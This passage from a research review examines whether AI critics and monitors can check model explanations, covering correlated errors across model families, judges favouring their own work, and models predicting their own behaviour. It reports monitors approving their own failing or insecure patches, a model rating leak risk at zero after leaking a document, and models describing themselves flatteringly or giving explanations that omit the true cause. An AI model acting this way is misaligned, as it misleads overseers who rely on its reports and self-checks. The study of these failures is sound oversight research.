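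Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well job applicants' CVs fitted job descriptions, a task closer to the hiring and loan decisions that people want explained. They defined a model's error as its rating minus a person's rating. The errors of two average models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65, and coming from the same company made no clear difference. This figure is probably too high, because the person's misjudgements enter both models' errors. If the person underrates a good applicant, two models that rate the applicant correctly appear to have made the same error.

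### Similarity rises with capability

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of similarity called CAPA. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but it calculates the agreement expected by chance from the models' accuracy. If two independent models each answer 70 per cent of four-option questions correctly, both will be right on 49 per cent of questions and both will be wrong on 9 per cent. When both are wrong, they will pick the same option a third of the time, which adds 3 per cent and brings their expected agreement to 52 per cent. If two models with that accuracy actually agree on 76 per cent of questions, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different options still count as similar.

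Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. On both sets of questions, the more accurate models' mistakes were more alike. The study dates from early 2025, so it can't show whether this trend has continued among the much stronger models released since.

They also tested how similarity affects a critic that has no answer key. Nine judge models decided whether free-text answers from up to 39 models were correct. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy (correlations of 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge). For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but 67 per cent of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41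 per cent of the time and Llama 3.1 70B was right 51 per cent of the time.

Similarity may also matter when one model trains another. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger model improved more on tasks where its mistakes had differed more from the smaller model's. Differences in accuracy explained part of this relation, but a weaker one remained after the researchers controlled for them.

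### Choosing a critic from another family

Gorbett and colleagues directly tested whether a checker misses fewer errors when it comes from another family, meaning a series of related models such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen. They used 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models judged claims from five datasets covering simple statements of fact, common misconceptions, yes-or-no questions about a passage, inferences from a text, and the sentiment of film reviews.

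For each claim, the researchers recorded two verdicts per model. One was the probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether the claim was true. The other came from a readout trained on labelled claims to predict truth from the model's activations. The researchers used the readouts to compare families. They tried two kinds of readout, one based on the difference between the average activations for true and false claims and the other on logistic regression.

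| Readout | Error correlation: same family → different families | False claims that both accept: same family → different families |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.36 → 0.26 | 9.8% → 8.9% |
| Logistic regression | 0.42 → 0.35 | 8.4% → 8.9% |

Pairs from different families had less correlated errors with both readouts, but shared errors barely fell with one and rose slightly with the other. The formula helps to explain this. If two models each accept 20 per cent of false claims, they share errors on 9.8 per cent of those claims when the correlation is 0.36 and on 8.2 per cent when it is 0.26. Lowering both error rates from 20 to about 17 per cent would reduce shared errors by the same amount without changing the correlation.

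The observed gain was smaller than that, partly because two of the five families contained only one model each. Those two models appeared only in mixed pairs and were less accurate than average. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, the rate of shared errors on the second readout was 8.4 per cent for both kinds of pair. The first readout still had a gain of about one point, but it was no longer statistically significant when they compared only models of similar size, which left few pairs to compare.

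Shared errors ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent across individual combinations of models and dataset, a far larger difference than that between families. Someone choosing a critic would therefore learn more by testing both models on a sample of labelled claims than by checking who made the models. The family comparison also covers only readouts, whereas most critics give their verdicts in text.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) found an even weaker family effect for numerical estimates. They gave 15 open models 529 questions whose answers people can only estimate, and measured each error in powers of ten. Two models' errors, averaged over many attempts at each question, had a correlation of 0.83. Measures less sensitive to a few extreme questions gave 0.64 to 0.67. The correlation was 0.833 for models of the same family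 and 0.825 for models of different families, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Fortuna and Bertalanič also found that accuracy mattered more than variety. They formed 4,928 mixed teams of models and averaged each team's estimates. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6 per cent compared with teams made from copies of one model. But no mixture did significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. Among the five-model mixtures, a team's error depended almost entirely on its members' average accuracy and hardly at all on how correlated their errors were.

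In another experiment, copies of the same model read one another's answers and revised their own. After two rounds, the typical spread of answers within a team had shrunk by 93 per cent, but the error the copies shared was essentially unchanged. If an explainer and its critic agree after exchanging comments, their agreement may likewise show only that one has persuaded the other.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three commercial models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes. Their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, and Spiro concludes that the three behave like a single oracle with noise. This conclusion is too strong because the study defines an error as the predicted probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two models that answered "50 per cent" to every question would have perfectly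 correlated errors under this definition, although they share no false belief. The outcome is part of both errors, so some of the correlation reflects events that were hard for anyone to predict.

### Reading activations instead of text

Two models could give the same wrong answer for different internal reasons, so a critic's errors might be more independent if it reads activations instead of text. Gorbett and colleagues found that they weren't, at least with the readouts they used.

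When the models answered in text, an average of 30.2 per cent of false claims were accepted by both models, largely because they answered yes too often. To make the comparison fair, the researchers raised the threshold for a yes until each model accepted as many claims as its readout did. Shared errors then fell to 13.3 per cent, compared with 9.1 per cent for the readout based on averages.

The remaining difference came almost entirely from the readouts' higher accuracy. Under the formula, the overlap expected by chance was 9.3 per cent for text and 5.4 per cent for readouts, while correlation added a similar amount to each, 4.0 and 3.7 per cent. The readouts' errors were no more independent, with an average correlation of 0.28 compared with 0.25 for text. The readouts also had an advantage in the comparison, because the researchers had trained them on labelled claims but used the text verdicts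 without any training.

Pairs of readouts still left most errors undetected. On average, the weaker readout rejected 39 to 43 per cent of the false claims that the better one accepted.

### Looking for shared errors without an answer key

In ordinary use, a critic's users have no answer key, so they can't calculate how strongly its errors correlate with the explainer's. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial substitute that uses pairs of opposite claims, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one, even if nobody knows which. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error.

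In their example, two models judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of these, both also accept the true claim. The check finds these 6 contradictions but misses the other 4 errors, so it proves that the models share errors on at least 6 per cent of the false claims.

Errors are hardest to catch when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. The models then agree with each other and don't contradict themselves, just as two correct models would, so someone who doesn't know which of the two numbers is larger can't tell from the verdicts that the models are wrong. Gorbett and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no analysis of unlabelled verdicts can measure how often these consistent errors occur.

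The check therefore finds more errors when the models contradict themselves more often. It caught 71 to 98 per cent of shared errors in text verdicts at the models' usual threshold. After the researchers corrected for the tendency to say yes, it caught 30 to 78 per cent, depending on the dataset. For readouts trained on both claims of each pair, it caught 5 to 77 per cent. The check works worst on models that answer consistently, which people would prefer to use as critics.

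The remaining risk can be large. On three of the datasets, with the same correction, 8 to 37 per cent of the pairs in which two models accepted the same claim involved a typical shared error. The check could prove only 2 to 11 per cent.

One could try the check on explanations by asking two critics about the statements "the applicant's age affected this decision" and "the applicant's age did not affect this decision". Critics that accept both statements must be wrong about one of them. But if the loan model used age and left it out of its explanation, both critics would more likely reject the first statement and accept the second, and the check would find nothing wrong.

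Gorbett and colleagues also trained a program to pick out shared errors among the claims that two models accepted, using both models' activations. It reached an AUROC of 0.82 on claims like those it had trained on, but only about 0.65 on new datasets. Combining the two models' activations worked no better than using the better model's alone. Logistic readouts trained to tell true claims from false ones did better than the program, with an AUROC of 0.90. This again suggests that the best way to find the errors that weaker checkers share is to use a more accurate one.

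### Why models make the same mistakes

The remedy for shared errors depends on their cause. If models fail on the same questions because those questions are hard, a more capable critic or outside evidence would help, but another model of the same strength would not. If they do so because they learned from the same text, a critic trained on different text might help.

The easiest explanation to test is that the answer key is wrong, since two models that both give the correct answer would then appear to share an error. Fortuna and Bertalanič searched for questions where the models agreed but were far from the official answer, and found 29 out of 529. They could independently check the answers to four of these, and the models were right on all four. Removing the 29 questions changed the models' average common error by only about 5 per cent. Gorbett and colleagues also found clearly correlated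 errors on simple factual statements, where almost none of the labels are wrong. Wrong answer keys therefore explain little of the correlation in these two studies.

Differences in question difficulty can make the errors of otherwise unrelated models correlate. Suppose two models never err on the easy half of a list of questions and independently err on 20 per cent of the hard half. Each has an overall error rate of 10 per cent, so if their errors were independent across the whole list, both would err on 1 per cent of the questions. They actually both err on 2 per cent, because all the errors fall in the hard half, and the correlation is 0.11. Gorbett and colleagues think something like this is likely in their data. In a preliminary test, Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain why similarity rises with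 capability.

Fortuna and Bertalanič found that all 15 of their models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. But this tendency explained only about 17 per cent of the variation in a typical model's errors between questions, and the models' errors remained strongly correlated after the researchers removed its effect.

There is little evidence on how architecture affects the errors that models share. Nearly all large language models use a design called the transformer. Goel and colleagues looked at models with a different design, Mamba, and tentatively concluded that changing the architecture may not be enough to make errors more diverse. Kim and colleagues found higher agreement among models with the same architecture, but this could be because those models share weights or training text.

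None of these studies directly tests the effect of shared training text, which would require training otherwise similar models on separate collections of text and comparing their mistakes. Two results hint at an effect. In the estimation study, models of the same generation had more similar errors than others (0.871 against 0.824), perhaps because they were trained on text from the same period. Spiro found that the three commercial models were biased on much the same topics as human forecasters had been before ChatGPT appeared, which would be expected if models learn people's mistakes from their writing. But that comparison covers only five topics, and the resemblance disappeared in forecasts made after ChatGPT's release.

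Training on another model's outputs could also pass on its mistakes. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, partly to avoid this effect, but a developer can train on text written by a rival's model. The near-identical errors of text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3 suggest some hidden connection, but its nature is unknown. It is also unknown how much of the general correlation comes from such training.

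### From facts to explanations

All these studies concern questions or claims about the world, so their results should carry over fairly well to factual errors in explanations, such as the false claim about null characters that three judge models accepted. The overlap in errors could be even larger for explanations. Gorbett and colleagues had models judge fixed lists of claims, and they warn that errors may be more correlated when one model judges text that another wrote.

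False self-reports and omissions are different because a critic can miss them even if everything it has learned about the world is correct. When the loan model attributes its decision to low income and leaves out age, two text-only critics may both accept the explanation because nothing in it looks wrong. They would both miss the omission even if they had different architectures and no training text in common. A third text-only critic would add no new evidence about what caused the decision.

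The nearest direct evidence comes from the planted errors in mathematical solutions, described earlier, that Mittal and Arike gave to three judges. If the misses of GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini on single steps were independent, the share of broken steps that all three caught would be the product of their detection rates:

0.827 × 0.947 × 0.920 = 72 per cent.

All three judges caught the same 79.8 per cent of the 450 broken steps. At least one judge missed each of the other 91, whereas independent errors would have produced about 126 such steps. Because the judges succeeded together more often than chance predicts, their misses must also have overlapped more than chance predicts.

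Mittal and Arike don't report the overlap for each pair of judges, but it can be calculated from their other counts. GPT-4.1 alone missed 40 of the 91 steps and o4-mini alone missed 4, which leaves 47. DeepSeek-V3.1 missed 24 of these and caught the other 23, which both OpenAI models must have missed. Similar subtractions give the overlaps for the other pairs.

| Pair of judges | Broken steps that both missed | Expected if independent | Error correlation |
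|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, both from OpenAI | at least 23 | 6 | at least 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 | 15 | 4 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini | 9 | 2 | 0.26 |

The errors of the two judges from the same company, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, overlapped most. o4-mini missed 36 broken steps. Adding DeepSeek-V3.1 as a second judge would have caught 27 of them, while adding GPT-4.1 would have caught at most 13. Part of DeepSeek-V3.1's advantage is that it flags more steps of any kind, including sound ones.

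A single pair from one company can't establish a family effect. Mittal and Arike also produced the broken steps through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. If an OpenAI model wrote them, they may have seemed unusually natural to OpenAI's judges.

Item difficulty alone could also produce the excess. Suppose one broken step in ten is so subtle that GPT-4.1 misses 90 per cent of such steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 50 per cent and o4-mini 70 per cent, and that the judges' misses are otherwise independent. If each judge's overall detection rate stayed the same, all three judges would catch a broken step about 81 per cent of the time, slightly more often than they did. There is some evidence of such a group, because the steps that every judge missed were typically changes in wording that left no visible inconsistency between symbols.

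Mittal and Arike describe the judges' errors as complementary and suggest that combining the judges could catch more than 98 per cent of the broken steps. This is possible despite the correlation, because all three judges missed few of the same steps. But if a step counts as suspect whenever any judge flags it, the combination would also wrongly flag at least 29.6 per cent of sound steps, which is DeepSeek-V3.1's own rate, and about 44 per cent if the judges' false alarms were independent.

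A majority vote would raise fewer false alarms, but correlation between judges limits how much extra judges can add. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study by Kohli (2026) in which a panel of nine leading judge models provided only about as much independent information as two. A standard formula, which Fortuna and Bertalanič also use, gives the effective number of judges as N / (1 + (N − 1)r), where N is the number of judges and r is their average correlation. By this formula, nine judges are equivalent to two independent ones when r is about 0.44.

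None of these studies tests whether critics from the same model family miss the same unfaithful explanations. Researchers could test this with explanations from the hint experiments. They would mix explanations that omit a hint known to have changed the answer with explanations that disclose it, and show them to several critics from each family without telling the critics what to look for. They could then compare how strongly the critics' misses correlate within and between families.

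Such an experiment should include a critic that can rerun the explainer. This critic misses a cause when it runs the wrong tests or when random variation hides the effect, so its misses should coincide less often with those of a critic that only reads the text. The misses may still overlap if a language model chooses the tests, because it may not test for the factors that a text-only critic overlooks.

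## Comparisons between a model checking itself and an outside critic

A critic that can rerun the explainer still has to decide which factors to test, and the explainer may be able to suggest some. It produced the answer, so it may have information about the answer's cause that no other model could get from the text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into models' internal workings, calls this the privileged access hypothesis. But when the explainer checks its own explanation, it is more likely than any other critic to repeat its mistakes, and it may judge its own work too leniently.

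If a loan model rejected an applicant because of age, its activations may contain traces of that influence, which an outside critic can't see. But if the model learned in training to associate age with risk, that association will probably also affect its judgement of whether the rejection was sound.

### How much an explanation helps an observer

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* looks for self-knowledge by measuring how much a model's explanations help other models predict its behaviour. For example, a model reads a patient's record, says whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. An observer model sees the record and the answer, then predicts what the first model will say about a second record. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. The second record comes from the same medical dataset and differs from the first in at most two features, such as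 age and type of chest pain.

The score is the share of the possible improvement in the observers' accuracy that the explanations achieve, as in the measure described at the start. With Google's Gemma 3 4B, accuracy rose from 70.4 to 81.2 per cent, for a score of 36.5 per cent. The study covered 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, with five observers and 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Explanations raised the observers' accuracy for every model, with scores from 11 to 36.5 per cent.

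Some of this gain may have little to do with self-knowledge. Without an explanation, the observers expected too many changes. When a model gave the same answer to both records, the observer Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 39 per cent of the time without the explanation and 20 per cent with it. Almost any sensible explanation might reduce these errors, so the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

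| Family of the model being predicted | Score with its own explanation | Score with another family's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

In every model family, a model's own explanations helped observers make correct predictions more than another model's explanations did, even when the other model was stronger. This is good evidence that explanations contain something specific to the model that wrote them. However, the other models' explanations helped about nine tenths as much. Since observers were right about 72 per cent of the time without any explanation, the advantage of a model's own explanations is roughly one extra correct prediction in a hundred.

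The source of this advantage is unclear. Most of these models could look back at the reasoning they wrote before answering, but the Gemma models, which write none, also had a small advantage. Mayne, Kang and colleagues, who ran the study, suggest that models might observe their own decision process or might simply have learned facts about themselves in training.

Some explanations also misled the observers: for 5 to 15 per cent of the pairs, depending on the model, all five predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, so the men died both times. Explanations of choices in such dilemmas scored only 6 per cent on average. Gemma 3 12B's scored −30 per cent, meaning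 observers predicted its choices better without the explanations.

### Forecasts of a model's own conduct

The evidence from Blandfort and Pawar is much less favourable, since the models' forecasts of their own behaviour had a correlation of only 0.04 with what they did. One of the nine tests measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, in each of many school and university subjects. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0 per cent for every subject, so its forecast gave no indication of which subjects it was more likely to give in on. Without any input from Llama, the average behaviour of the other models predicted the differences between subjects with a correlation of 0.37.

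Models were also worse than an outsider at using evidence about themselves. When the researchers gave each model a record of its behaviour in other situations, its predictions correlated with its actual behaviour at 0.19. The outsider, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 from the same records.

Models also described themselves flatteringly. On tests of harmful conduct, they predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for "capable AI agents in general". On a test of ability, they predicted higher scores for themselves.

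The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they test different things. In the first, a model explains a decision it has made, and the observer applies that explanation to a very similar case. In the second, the model forecasts how often it will do something, based on a general description. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that forecasting is harder because no single run of the model contains such a rate, whereas the factors behind one answer are at least present in the computation that produces it.

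That can't be the whole difference. Cheah and colleagues also asked about single decisions, and before training, their models could barely tell whether an inserted word had changed their answer. But an explanation can help an observer even if the model lacks this kind of knowledge. A model that cites chest pain in one diagnosis may well give weight to chest pain in the next, even if something else decided the first. Both studies also found only a small advantage to being the model in question. When models in Blandfort and Pawar's tests saw the exact test questions, their predictions had a correlation of 0.27 with their own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models.

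### Whether another model can learn the same things

A stricter test of privileged access is to train two models on the same facts about one of them. If that model has extra information about itself, it should learn to predict its own behaviour better than the other model does.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, ran this test using oddities in models' ordinary behaviour. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was asked to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min), and misstated the range of numbers the function returns in 26 of 30 attempts. An investigating model hypothesised that the parameter names were causing the error. When it renamed them *a* and *b*, Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 attempts. The researchers used many such experiments to produce yes-or-no questions with known answers, such as whether renaming the parameters would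 change Gemma's description.

Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B were each trained on questions about their own behaviour and on questions about the other's. Each model learned to predict the other as well as the other predicted itself. Training on such questions considerably improved models' predictions about themselves, but only to about the level that Claude Opus 4.8 reached by reading the same conversation, without special training.

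Access to activations didn't help the outside model either. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three kinds of tools that turn activations into readable descriptions, but its predictions were no better than those it made from the conversation alone. The descriptions usually covered both the feature and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other. Karvonen and colleagues didn't let the model alter the activations, because that would nearly amount to running the experiment whose result it had to predict.

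Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, found that a model has an advantage in explaining itself. They trained several models to describe what particular patterns in Llama 3.1 8B's activations represent. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100, compared with 70.3 for Qwen3-8B and at most 74.1 for the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. But two closely related models, Llama 3 8B and a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions, scored 77.0 and 77.1. The advantage therefore seems to come from having similar internals rather than from being the same model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar dispute over whether models' success at predicting themselves is just a case of similar models predicting one another well.

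A critic closely related to the model it checks may be better at interpreting that model's internals, but it is also more likely to share its errors.

### Leniency towards a model's own work

In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that models comparing news summaries preferred their own, and that this preference correlated with their ability to recognise their own text. Many studies of self-preference followed.

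Much of this preference may come from guesswork rather than authorship, because a model that has answered a question wrongly may be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) repeated four earlier studies, including Panickssery's, and controlled for this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer. Judges often chose the substitute too, which accounted for about 90 per cent of the measured self-preference on average. Some real bias remained. On one test of helpfulness, Gemma 2 9B favoured its own inferior answers by 23 percentage points more than it favoured the substitutes.

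This result partly counters the claim that models favour themselves, but it doesn't make self-checking safer, because a judge that can't recognise a wrong answer will often approve its own mistakes. The result also suggests that replacing the judge with another model of similar ability may achieve little.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, isolated a different effect by changing only where the work appeared. They had ten models rate work such as computer code from 0 to 10. The code appeared in a user's message in a new conversation in the baseline condition, and as something the model had written in the current conversation in the others.

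In one experiment, the models tried to fix bugs in real software, and tests showed which fixes worked. When a model rated its fix in a new conversation, the ratings separated working fixes from failing ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated the fix in its next message, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the fix in the same message. In these two cases, ratings rose more for failing fixes than for working ones, which made them harder to tell apart.

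Another experiment planted comments in code to lead models into writing insecure patches. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as the model's own earlier work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document as 9 or 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 after leaking it. Giving a model more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

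Developers can easily miss this effect because they often test monitors on a fixed set of examples from people or other models. When Khullar and colleagues inserted another model's code into the conversation as if the monitor had written it, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. The bias was strong only when the monitor had written the code itself, which suggests that it somehow recognises its own work. Suppose failing patches in a fixed test set get an average rating of 3, and a developer blocks anything below 5. If the monitor gives its own failing patches an average of 5, about half of them could get through, even though the developer expected few to, based on the test.

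The bias is not universal. When tested on essays they had not written, seven of the ten models judged an essay more harshly if it was presented as their own.

Telling a model who wrote the code usually changed its average rating by no more than half a point out of 10. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) puts more weight on such labels. Its ten judges rated lists of story elements from 1 to 7, and gave about 0.4 points more to a list labelled "your own selection" than to one labelled as another model's, regardless of who had chosen it. The two results are fairly close, since 0.4 points is about 7 per cent of the range of one scale and half a point is 5 per cent of the other, and the label is easy to leave out in any case.

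### Mistakes that survive a fresh session

The easiest remedy is to have the same model check the work in a new session. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposed this for code and documents and reported that it found more errors. A later study by the same author, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), weakens that claim. It used 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, apparently all written by Claude Opus 4.6, with five planted errors in each. Claude's F1 score for finding the errors was 27.1 per cent in the original session and 28.6 per cent in a new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison is also imperfect, because only the reviewer in the original session could see the user's request, and the records of Claude's reviews don't include its raw output.

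OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did not score significantly better than Claude in a new session, but the two found partly different errors. Together, one review from each found 56.7 per cent of the planted errors, while two new-session reviews by Claude found 42.7 per cent. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from the difference between the models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper outside reviewer, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

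Khullar and colleagues found a clearer benefit from a new conversation than Song did, perhaps because their models only had to rate a patch. Song's reviewers had to find specific errors, and a stricter reviewer can still miss them.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can favour its own errors even in a new session. Six models answered questions about medical images, then judged wrong answers from all six without knowing who had written them. For every model, the odds of accepting an error were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the error was its own, after the researchers adjusted for lenient judges and for errors that all the models found convincing. At those ratios, a model that accepts 60 per cent of other models' errors would accept between 78 and 93 per cent of its own.

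The bias can occur even when a model doesn't recognise its own work, because its errors are answers it was inclined to give and is likely to find convincing again. When the models solved the problems again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, they gave the same or a compatible answer 79 per cent of the time.

Asking a narrower question helped somewhat. Jin and colleagues had a model identify a visible detail that would distinguish its answer from a rival one, then asked about that detail in a new session without showing either answer. This caught 24 per cent of the wrong answers the model had accepted, but also overturned 12 per cent of the right ones.

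A different model should be less likely to repeat the explainer's errors. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models and found that checking by a model from another family improved answers more than self-checking did. But the studies of shared errors found only a small benefit from changing families, and in Cross-Refine outside critics mostly did worse than self-feedback on health claims. A critic can also be too weak to catch errors. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 had trouble finding them in mathematics written by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

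These checking experiments all concern the quality of answers, code or documents, and none tests whether an explanation is faithful. Using a new session to check faithfulness has another drawback, because the model no longer continues from the activations that produced the answer. It becomes a text-only critic with the explainer's weights. It may be less lenient, but it may also lose any privileged access it had.

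### Asking the explainer and testing the reply

A critic can use information the explainer has about itself without trusting its judgement. In the loan case, the critic would prompt the explainer, in the original conversation, for changes to the form that would reverse the decision, then submit the changed forms in new sessions. A mistaken suggestion would waste only a few reruns, and one that made the explainer look good wouldn't count as evidence by itself. The explainer might still leave out age, so the critic would also need to test some factors of its own choosing.

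Researchers have tried parts of this design. Madsen and colleagues asked Llama 2 for an edit to a CV and then tested the edit, as described at the start. Karvonen and colleagues asked models about edits that an investigator had already tested. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), a second model reads the explainer's reasoning and writes new questions to check whether the explainer follows that reasoning and whether the reasoning leaves anything out. According to Karvonen and colleagues, this method produced a gain of 35 percentage points with planted hints, but only 2 points on more general questions.

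Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to explain their behaviour in their own words, which is closer to asking them for suggestions. A large Qwen model got better at recognising when a hint had driven its answer, improving from 59 to 68 per cent accuracy, but an 8-billion-parameter one did not improve. For other behaviours, the trained explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific and often wrong claims about what would change the behaviour. Unlike an observer who only reads these claims, a critic that runs the proposed edits can discard the false ones.

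None of these studies tests whether the explainer's suggestions are better than an outsider's. The search for hidden biases by Arcuschin and colleagues, in which o3 proposed the factors to test, could be adapted to test this. The explainer would propose a second list of the same length, and the researchers would count the real influences that each list contained and the other lacked.
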